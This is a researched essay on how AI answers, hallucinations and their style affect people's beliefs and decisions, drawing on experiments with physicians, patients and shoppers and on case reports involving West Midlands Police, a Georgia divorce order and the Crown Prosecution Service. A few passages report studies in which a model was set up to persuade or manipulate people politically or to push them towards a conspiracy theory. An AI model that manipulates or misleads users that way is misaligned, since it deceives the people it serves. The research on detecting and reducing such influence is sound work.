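If readers can't judge whether an answer is true, they may judge it by its style. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 US adults rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The researchers varied how detailed each response was and how confident it sounded. Detailed responses had at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one source and one fact. The tone was hedged (with words such as "might"), plain, or emphatic (with words such as "undoubtedly").

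Plain responses moved people's ratings furthest towards the AI's position, by 15.6 points out of 100, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. Detailed responses had more influence than brief ones. Plain responses also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses did not. The model used plain wording by default, so a hallucination usually comes in the most persuasive of the three tones without anyone intending it.

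The AI's factual answers in this study were always correct, so the study tested the effect of style, not of errors. Being persuaded helped people here, raising their accuracy on the factual claims from 63% to 80%. The same style probably makes false answers more persuasive too. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect answers in that research, perhaps because they make checking easier. This benefit may be smaller outside the laboratory, since people click on a source cited in a Google AI Overview in only about 1% of visits.

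A correct answer can also leave someone misinformed if they misread it. Wu and colleagues' participants misread which side the AI had taken in almost 10% of cases. In about three quarters of those cases, they then moved away from the AI's actual position. An audit that grades only the text of an answer would miss these mistakes. People also misread web pages, so these mistakes are evidence against chatbots only if chatbot answers are easier to misread.

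### Warnings and corrections

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings like this have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they review. In one study they discuss, information about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers did not substantially lower people's trust in AI content or their sense that it was correct. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Jones and colleagues told their participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the second experiment, about nine in ten still switched to the adviser's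 last answer, but there was no unwarned group to show whether the warning had reduced that share.

A different warning worked much better. Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model set up to change their views. Some first read a short notice that people can prompt such models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Without the notice, attitudes changed by an average of about 8 points out of 100. The notice cut that change by 48% and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the model would take added no detectable protection.

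This warning probably worked because it gave people a motive to look out for. A hallucination has no motive, so suspecting a hidden agenda won't help anyone notice an error such as a wrong dose. The warning also mentioned honest mistakes, but Orchinik and Rand measured political attitudes rather than factual beliefs, so they could not test whether that part helped. They also did not test whether the warning made people resist accurate arguments. If it did, a similar warning on an ordinary chatbot might lead people to reject many true answers along with some false ones.

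Warnings about particular weaknesses may work better against hallucinations. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. With a notice that chatbots often miss recent changes in election law, a voter would at least know which answer to check.

Corrections can undo a false belief if they come quickly and address the claims behind it. At the end of their experiments, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted one by one in a second conversation. Among people whom the standard GPT-4o had pushed towards a conspiracy theory, belief in it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation.

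Other corrections have worked less well. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a 2019 review of many experiments, which found that corrections usually reduce the influence of misinformation without removing it. Costello and colleagues tested correction under unusually good conditions, because participants received it within minutes from a source with access to exactly what they had been told.

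Practice with corrections may not teach people to spot new falsehoods. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs with false captions. A chatbot that led them through the evidence produced the largest immediate improvement, but the effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, when participants judged images without help, the advantage had disappeared, and those who had used the chatbot had declined relative to the control group.

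Someone also has to know about an error before they can correct it. Costello and colleagues had a record of every claim their model made, but usually nobody keeps track of what a chatbot tells someone at home.

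## Experiments on whether people act on wrong AI advice

Experiments on decisions record what people choose, so they usually test two steps of the threat model together, whether someone catches an error and whether an uncaught error changes what they do. In the worked example, the chance that an error goes uncaught and changes the decision was 3%. Nearly all of these experiments use written cases or imaginary purchases, so a bad choice has no real consequences for the participant.

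### Doctors who received seeded errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of an automated system's recommendations. The physicians had some preparation for resisting it, since all had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can and can't do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their ordinary references. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

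Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice, and sensible next steps, according to the plan the researchers filed before the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with seeded errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the final diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%.

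These averages understate the effect of a single false answer, because half of the second group's cases contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group averaged about 62% on the three cases with errors, 23 points below the first group. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the rest were unaffected, scores fell by about 33 points among those who read a false recommendation.

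The same calculation for the final diagnosis gives a drop of about 29 points on the cases with errors. According to the trial record on MedPath, participants earned full marks for the best diagnosis, half for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one. A drop of 29 points therefore means at least 29% of those diagnoses got worse, roughly ten times the 3% in the worked example. The 3% was an invented figure for all kinds of decisions, and it looks far too low for a doctor who has about 12 minutes per case and a plausible recommendation.

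Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of a false answer, not the net effect of having ChatGPT. ChatGPT's recommendations were also wrong by design in half of the second group's cases. If a false answer causes a 23-point loss and an AI system gives one in 5% of cases, the average loss is only about one point, which the benefit of the correct answers could easily outweigh.

Two other trials included doctors without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also from Pakistan, 58 physicians trained to use AI completed up to six cases each. Those with a language model scored 71.4% on average, and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% and those without one 74%, a difference that could easily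 be due to chance. The training may explain why only the Pakistani trial found a large benefit, but its physicians also scored far lower without AI, so they had more room to improve.

Physicians with a half-sabotaged ChatGPT scored 73.3% in one trial and physicians with no AI scored 42.6% in another, but these scores can't be compared directly because the cases probably differed in difficulty. The same comparison would also lead to the implausible conclusion that an AI that was wrong every time is better than no AI, since physicians scored about 62% on the cases with errors. Only a trial that includes error-free AI, flawed AI and no AI could make the comparison properly.

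### Whether it matters that the advice comes from AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that any inaccurate information harms reasoning in this way. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might have done the same damage as one from ChatGPT, and the trial can't rule this out because all its seeded errors came from ChatGPT.

*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a 2021 trial with a simulated patient that predates ChatGPT, supports the reply. In the control group, 20 of 21 physicians reached the correct diagnosis. Another 23 physicians first received a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of these, 15 reached the correct diagnosis and six kept the wrong one. The share who were correct was 30 percentage points lower than in the control group. This is about the same size as the estimated drop for ChatGPT's errors, although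 the cases and the scoring were different.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some doctors a wrong recommendation from an AI system and others the same recommendation from a colleague. They would also need groups given the correct recommendation from each source, and a group given no advice. If the wrong recommendation did as much damage when it came from a colleague as when it came from AI, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it did more damage when it came from AI, doctors would be deferring to the AI itself as well as to the content of the advice.

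Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run most of this experiment in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays to 265 physicians, of whom 138 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six of the X-rays and inaccurate for two. The researchers told about half the physicians that the advice came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists' diagnoses were about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians' were about 38% better. The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to either group.

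This supports what Zwaan and colleagues say about the label. But a chatbot also differs from a colleague in that it writes long, fluent explanations on demand and answers follow-up questions. Gaube and colleagues kept the wording the same, so they couldn't test whether an AI's style makes its errors more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that people accepted a chatbot's answers more often than another participant's, but the chatbot and the participant also argued differently. A better experiment would vary the label and the writing separately.

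Gaube and colleagues also had no group without advice, so they couldn't test whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. In that study, incorrect AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

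If Zwaan and colleagues are right, AI errors are still harmful, but only about as harmful as the same errors from anyone else. The harm from each source then depends on how often it is wrong and how many people consult it.

### Which doctors follow wrong advice

Susceptibility to wrong advice varied a lot in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, which gave each participant two cases with inaccurate advice. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Radiologists did better as a group, but two cases per person are too few to judge how susceptible any individual is.

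In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones, but still lowered their accuracy considerably. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

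Doctors may be less easily swayed by AI advice when they see real patients, but the evidence is thin. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers checked whether doctors had copied its content and found that notes by doctors who had its help were almost indistinguishable from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors adopt the chatbot's errors. If its suggestions mostly matched what doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look alike however much the doctors relied on it.

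### Members of the public with a medical problem

Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors with which to check a false answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults in 2024 and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

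Because the fourth group had no AI, the experiment tested the net effect of access. All three groups with AI were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without AI. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which was the actual decision. Overall, people chose correctly only about 43% of the time.

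When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time. Most of this gap of at least 60 percentage points seems to have causes other than hallucination.

In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, which accounts for about 26 points of the gap. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the participant's first message left out important information in 16. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. If someone mentions a headache but not a stiff neck, the model may give a sensible answer to that description and still miss the condition. This failure of communication could happen even if the model never stated anything false.

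The other 34 points or more were lost after a model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were on the lists, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The effects of wrong suggestions and poor communication are hard to separate here, because the models both gave people wrong conditions to choose from and failed to make clear which suggestion was best.

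Some of the answers were dangerous. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another model recommended part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Bean and colleagues did not estimate how many wrong decisions such answers caused, so the share of the harm that comes from false statements is unknown.

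The models' own mistakes mattered more for the level of care. Given the full scenario, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so someone who copied them exactly would still have been wrong in 44% of cases. Conversations with people lowered accuracy by about 13 points. All four groups also tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Under the threat model, this is the more dangerous mistake, but people who used a search engine or their own knowledge made it too.

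These models are now old, and current ones would surely do better alone, but it is less certain that their users would also do better. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' success on a scenario also had no relation to real people's success on it. A company that tests its medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works with real ones.

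### How often doctors are wrong without AI

Doctors also make false diagnoses, so an AI's errors should be compared with theirs. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results, published in *Science*, for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, ordering tests and debating the results before settling on an answer. Park (2026), in the Korean news outlet iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from US emergency departments, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

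An AI system that misdiagnoses 17 patients in 100 looks alarming by itself. On the same cases, a physician with references would misdiagnose 64.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI because, as Park notes, specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this difficult, and the study tested neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft also developed the system it was testing. But the gap is so large, even on the more ordinary emergency cases, that accounting for these problems would probably narrow it without reversing it. Microsoft has begun a study with patients at a hospital in Boston.

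MAI-DxO also avoids one of the problems Bean and colleagues found, because it requests the information it needs. But a written case contains that information, while a real patient may have forgotten when the pain began or not mention it.

The Microsoft study compared AI alone with doctors alone, so it doesn't show how well a doctor using MAI-DxO would do. Such a doctor could follow the system's wrong answers, as many of Qazi and colleagues' physicians did with ChatGPT, or overrule its right ones. In the Pakistani trial that included physicians without AI, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than physicians who had access to it, so those physicians lost more points by not following its good advice than they would have lost by copying all its answers. If the same holds for better systems, urging doctors to be more suspicious of AI could lead to more wrong diagnoses.

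### Choosing a car with an AI search tool

Shoppers who don't use AI ordinarily use a search engine. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based search on decision making*, had people research cars with either a traditional search engine or an AI search tool that occasionally gave wrong information. People with the AI tool needed fewer queries, but they tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where their accuracy was low, according to Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*. They were also more satisfied with the experience, even when they made less accurate decisions, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. A shop that judged such a tool by customer satisfaction would therefore not notice that it was leading people to worse choices.

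Yazan and colleagues describe another experiment, by Kaiser and colleagues, in which people picked the best of several options using either Google or ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT visited fewer websites and did just as well. Together, the two experiments suggest that the net effect of access to AI depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong about the topic.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues divide the response to an AI answer into three parts. Skepticism is recognising that the answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. One doesn't have to lead to the next. A shopper may doubt an AI's figure for a car's fuel consumption but use it anyway because looking it up is tedious, or reject it without checking.

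Most studies measure only reliance. Of the 18 that Blanchard and colleagues list, all examined reliance, six examined verification, and two examined skepticism. Results on reliance alone are harder to use because they don't show why people accepted wrong advice. A doctor who accepts a false diagnosis from ChatGPT may never have doubted it, in which case a warning might help, or she may have looked it up and found nothing to contradict it, in which case she needs a better reference.

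Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but followed it just as often. Physicians in both groups were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some evidently had doubts that did not change their decisions.

Yazan and colleagues tracked whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions with the chatbot's answer to each, and half the answers were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, and the wrong one was the malaria mosquito. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether someone checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots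 and hardly on the answer itself.

This is a problem for the threat model's *d*, the chance that someone catches an error. An average *d* of 50% could mean that everyone catches half the errors, or that half the people catch them all and the rest catch none. In the second case, the harm falls entirely on the people who never check, and asking everyone to check more would mostly influence those who already do.

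Checking also helped less than one might expect. People who consulted a second AI system got more questions right, but people who searched the web did not. Participants chose their own source, so those who consulted a second AI system may already have been better at this kind of task.

Blanchard and colleagues summarise a study in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and watched how 77 people worked. Those who relied on the chatbot most copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task carefully. Some hesitated over the false information before accepting it, which a questionnaire at the end would probably have missed.

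### Warnings, sources, highlights and explanations

The simplest way a company can try to help users notice errors is to show a general warning. In a trial that Blanchard and colleagues cite, medical students saw ChatGPT's recommendations with or without the standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not change how much of ChatGPT's diagnostic advice they took. This is unsurprising, because most chatbot users have seen such notices hundreds of times, and a notice that appears under every answer doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

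A warning strong enough to change behaviour can also do harm by making people reject right answers. Suppose an AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people accept 90% of each. If a warning lowers both rates to 80%, they act on 10 fewer wrong answers but reject 90 more right ones. The warning is worth having if people then find the right answer elsewhere, or if acting on a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Otherwise it does more harm than good, and a useful remedy would have to lower acceptance of wrong answers by more than it lowers acceptance of right ones.

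Few remedies have passed that test. In another study in the review, Bo and colleagues tested three on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems with AI advice: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied the answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out. All three reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions. But they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the AI, and some participants became more confident after relying on it inappropriately.

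Highlighting may work better on simpler tasks. Blanchard and colleagues count it among the cues that have changed people's behaviour, but they think companies are unlikely to adopt it. It draws attention to the product's faults, and it can only mark errors in output the model is somewhat uncertain about. In another approach, researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, which brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

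In a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Yazan and colleagues, having the AI express uncertainty did not fully solve the problem. The AI expressed uncertainty in some of its answers, and participants could consult other sources. Those who searched the web agreed with the AI less blindly and got more answers right. But overall, participants were less accurate with the AI than without it.

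Source links seem more promising than warnings, and a short passage may be even better than a link. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some its three most relevant paragraphs, and some an AI-written explanation of the answer. People checked the facts faster with the paragraphs than with the whole article, and about as accurately. Those with the explanations were also fast, but they missed more of the errors.

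The study's design put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. But the result agrees with other research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, where explanations made answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. Irons and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that people relied more on wrong answers when the answers were complex, such as a study's main finding rather than its location. For complex answers, reading the whole article may be safer than reading three paragraphs.

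A follow-up to the physicians' trial tested a more specific warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberately inserted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of three ratings from language models of different families. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

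| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Medical students, ChatGPT's diagnostic advice | No detectable change in how much advice they took |
| Disclaimer, highlighting or implied answer | 400 people, logic and estimation problems | Less reliance on wrong answers in some versions, but generally no better at telling when to rely |
| Source passages | Irons and colleagues, 30% of facts wrong | Faster than the full text and about as accurate |
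| AI explanation | Irons and colleagues, 30% of facts wrong | Faster than the full text, but people missed more errors |
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | 72 physicians, errors in three of six cases | Scores 7.6 points higher |

Of these remedies, the traffic light has the best evidence of improving an actual decision. The score covers all six cases, so the 7.6-point gain already accounts for any correct recommendations that physicians rejected because of the light. The gain is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to seeded errors in the first trial, but the interval is wide. The follow-up also had no group with error-free recommendations, so it can't show how much of the damage the light undid. Physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either one might account for most of the gain.

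This remedy may look better than it is because the researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves. There was no particular reason for the three models that rated the recommendations to make the same errors. But many models sometimes produce the same hallucination, as when five of six chatbots gave voters the same outdated deadline in Arizona. All three models might agree with ChatGPT on an error like that, which would turn the light green.

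## Case reports of decisions that used invented facts

Researchers can measure the effect of a false answer in an experiment by comparing people who received it with people who received a correct one. A police force or a court decides only once, with the false statement already in its papers, so anyone judging whether it would otherwise have decided differently has to rely on dates, documents and people's own accounts. Lawyers call this the "but for" test: would the result have been the same but for the mistake?

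Sometimes the dates are enough to rule out a false statement as the cause of a decision, because nobody had read it before the decision was made. In other cases, the decision had enough true support to stand without the false statement. Occasionally somebody makes the decision again without the false statement, and comparing the two decisions is the closest a single case comes to having a control group.

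### The match that Copilot invented

Birmingham City Council barred visiting supporters from a football match between the local club Aston Villa and the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The council acted on the advice of its safety advisory group, which had followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police, according to the Home Secretary's statement in Parallel Parliament (2026). A police report to the group mentioned a match in November 2023 between Maccabi and West Ham United, a London club, but Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented that match.

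*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reconstructs most of what happened. Cooke, then chief inspector of the police forces of England and Wales, received about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable at the time, gave the date of the Copilot search in a letter to Parliament. A later report by MPs, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), covers the letters between the police and the safety group. In the table, the gold commander is the officer who set the strategy for the operation, and the silver commander is the one who turned it into a plan.

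| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emails the result to the silver commander |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs the first gold meeting on the invented match |
| 1 October | An officer speaks to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam |
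| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the safety group orally |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate statements about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises barring Maccabi's fans |
| 24 October | The group meets again and receives a written report that includes the invented match |

The written report reached the group eight days after it had advised the ban, so nothing that first appeared in the report can have caused that advice. Cooke also reviewed recordings of the two oral briefings and found that the silver commander's briefing on 7 October was not materially inaccurate, and that the one on 16 October did not repeat the errors in the gold commander's letter. However, in an update on its investigation, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates police misconduct, described the briefing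 of 24 October as the one that "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans" (IOPC, 2026). On Cooke's dates, that could be true only of a decision to keep the ban.

But the silver commander received the invented match seven weeks before the police put it in the report, and noted it in the plan. Cooke concluded that the inaccuracies in the force's documents would have been "in the gold and silver commanders' minds" when they decided what to recommend. A false belief can influence advice without appearing in it, so accurate oral briefings don't prove that AI had no influence.

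The same dates make it unlikely that the invented match was decisive. The silver commander knew about it for almost four weeks while the force was still planning to admit Maccabi's supporters. The force changed its position after speaking to the Dutch police and reading official Dutch reports. The committee, citing a review by the UK Football Policing Unit, called the force's assessment of Amsterdam the "tipping point". The match was also weak evidence for a ban, since the sentence Cooke quotes from the report gives the opponent, competition and date but mentions no trouble. A speaker in a later Commons debate, reported in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, described the match as one of the reasons cited for the ban. It may have been cited without having persuaded the force.

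### What else persuaded the police

Copilot's answers about the disorder in Amsterdam may have mattered more than the invented match. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder also came from a Copilot query. On 9 October, the chair of the safety group asked the police for a clearer rationale because the proposal to exclude away fans had met with "challenge". The gold commander replied the next day that people "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was organised and targeted Muslim communities. According to the Dutch police, one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. The commander's claims were central to the argument for a ban, unlike the invented match, and they reached the chair six days before the group gave its advice.

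The committee does not specify which claims came from the AI search or when the force ran it. The police already preferred to exclude away fans by 9 October, so a search run to answer the chair can't have created that preference, though it may have helped persuade the group. An earlier search may have shaped the commanders' own view.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and traced only one of them, the match, to AI. Some of the other seven look like ordinary human mistakes. For example, the police reported that 5,000 officers had been deployed in the Netherlands. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. The police also wrote of "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers", although one of the official Dutch reports refers to a single assault on a driver. Cooke concluded,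 and the committee agreed, that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view, had influenced the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them.

The police also had real reasons for concern, including intelligence received in early September that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Two councillors who had campaigned against the match were members of the safety group, and the committee could not rule out that politics influenced the decision.

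Even without Copilot, the police would probably have recommended the ban and the group would probably have accepted it, because so many other pressures favored it. The record therefore doesn't establish that AI caused the ban, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed. The police used false statements from Copilot when they argued for the ban, and the committee found that the information the force failed to check before judging the fans unusually dangerous included AI-generated falsehoods.

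A separate question is whether the group would have lifted the ban at its meeting on 24 October if its members had received an accurate report. The government wanted other options, and the chair had asked for information robust enough to support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". This time the group itself received the false statements, so they were more likely to influence its decision. But the decision mattered less in practice, because Maccabi Tel Aviv had announced on 20 October that it would decline any tickets even if the council lifted the ban.

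### How the invention survived seven weeks

Checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the invented match. It passed from a search result to an email, a plan, a briefing and finally a formal report. At each step it looked more like police intelligence and less like a chatbot's answer, so later readers had less reason to question it. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure and that the officer responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The safety group was supposed to be another check, but the committee found that its members didn't challenge the police enough. In Cooke's view, the police had argued so forcefully that the group had little choice but to accept their case.

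The force had not authorised the use of Copilot, which may have made matters worse, because staff who use a tool without permission have a reason not to mention it. The newspaper The JC reported that an ethics panel had questioned whether the force should use AI at all. Chief Constable Guildford told the committee in December that the false match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. Neither statement was true, but the committee found that Guildford had not intended to mislead it, since nobody had told him about Copilot. The inspectors learned the truth from another interviewee, who called the error "an AI hallucination". Without an inspection, the error might have been recorded as a careless web search.

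In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people. It had found indications of possible gross misconduct by three of them: Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member. The other two, both officers, were under investigation for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stressed that the investigations might not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

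The inspectorate published its wider findings the following month. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 other recommendations. Under these, chief constables should set up strong quality checks on intelligence that staff prepare with AI, and members of safety groups should declare when they have used AI. A declaration would have helped here because the commanders would have known to check the match, but it would not have addressed the errors that people made without AI.

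### A divorce order in Georgia

Courts usually give written reasons, so it is easier to see whether a false statement formed part of a decision. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman asked a trial court in Georgia to reopen her divorce. She argued that her husband had wrongly notified her of the case through a public notice instead of delivering the papers to her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. She pointed this out on appeal, and the appeals court vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

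The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appears to have written the order too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* explains that judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to draft orders for them to sign. This saves time, but the judge's stated reasons may begin as one side's argument, and a false citation can pass from a filing into a ruling if the judge doesn't check it.

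The lower court had relied on false citations from the same lawyer without looking them up, but the appeal judges checked. Of the 15 citations in the lawyer's brief to them, 11 were bogus. One was a supposed 2009 decision by the Georgia Supreme Court that would have supported an award of legal fees to the husband. The judges could not find the case, refused the fees and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed.

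They did not decide who or what had put the invented cases in the order, and could only speculate that AI had produced the brief. They also did not find that the trial judge would have reopened the divorce without the two cases. So we know that the order used invented cases, but not that the woman lost because of them. The new hearing is close to a rerun of the decision without the invented cases, but the judge would now know that the husband's lawyer had cited cases that don't exist, and might trust the rest of the argument less.

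### Two errors by the Crown Prosecution Service

An English extradition case shows that invented precedents can reach a court and still do little damage. Two people were appealing against orders to send them to Romania to serve sentences. The Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, opposed the appeals and cited two nonexistent cases in its written grounds. A junior barrister then repeated the citations in another document. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1603*, the first filing was made in June 2025 and the errors came to light before the hearing in February 2026. The judge dismissed the appeals in July 2026.

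The invented cases almost certainly made no difference to that result. According to the Law Gazette, the CPS had cited them to show that courts still followed the reasoning of a real 2008 House of Lords decision. It did not rely on them in its skeleton argument, the written outline of its case for the hearing. By then, everyone involved knew the two cases did not exist.

Even so, the error went unnoticed for months. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that the citations were already before the court at the permission stage, when a judge considers whether an appeal should go ahead, and nobody noticed them. The appeals still went to a full hearing, but this was partly luck, because the first judge had not spotted the invented cases.

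The CPS told the court that AI may have been "the immediate source of the error" but that "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify", according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. That distinction may help an employer decide what to change. But both were causes under the "but for" test, because the false citations would not have reached the court if the AI system had not invented them or if somebody had looked them up.

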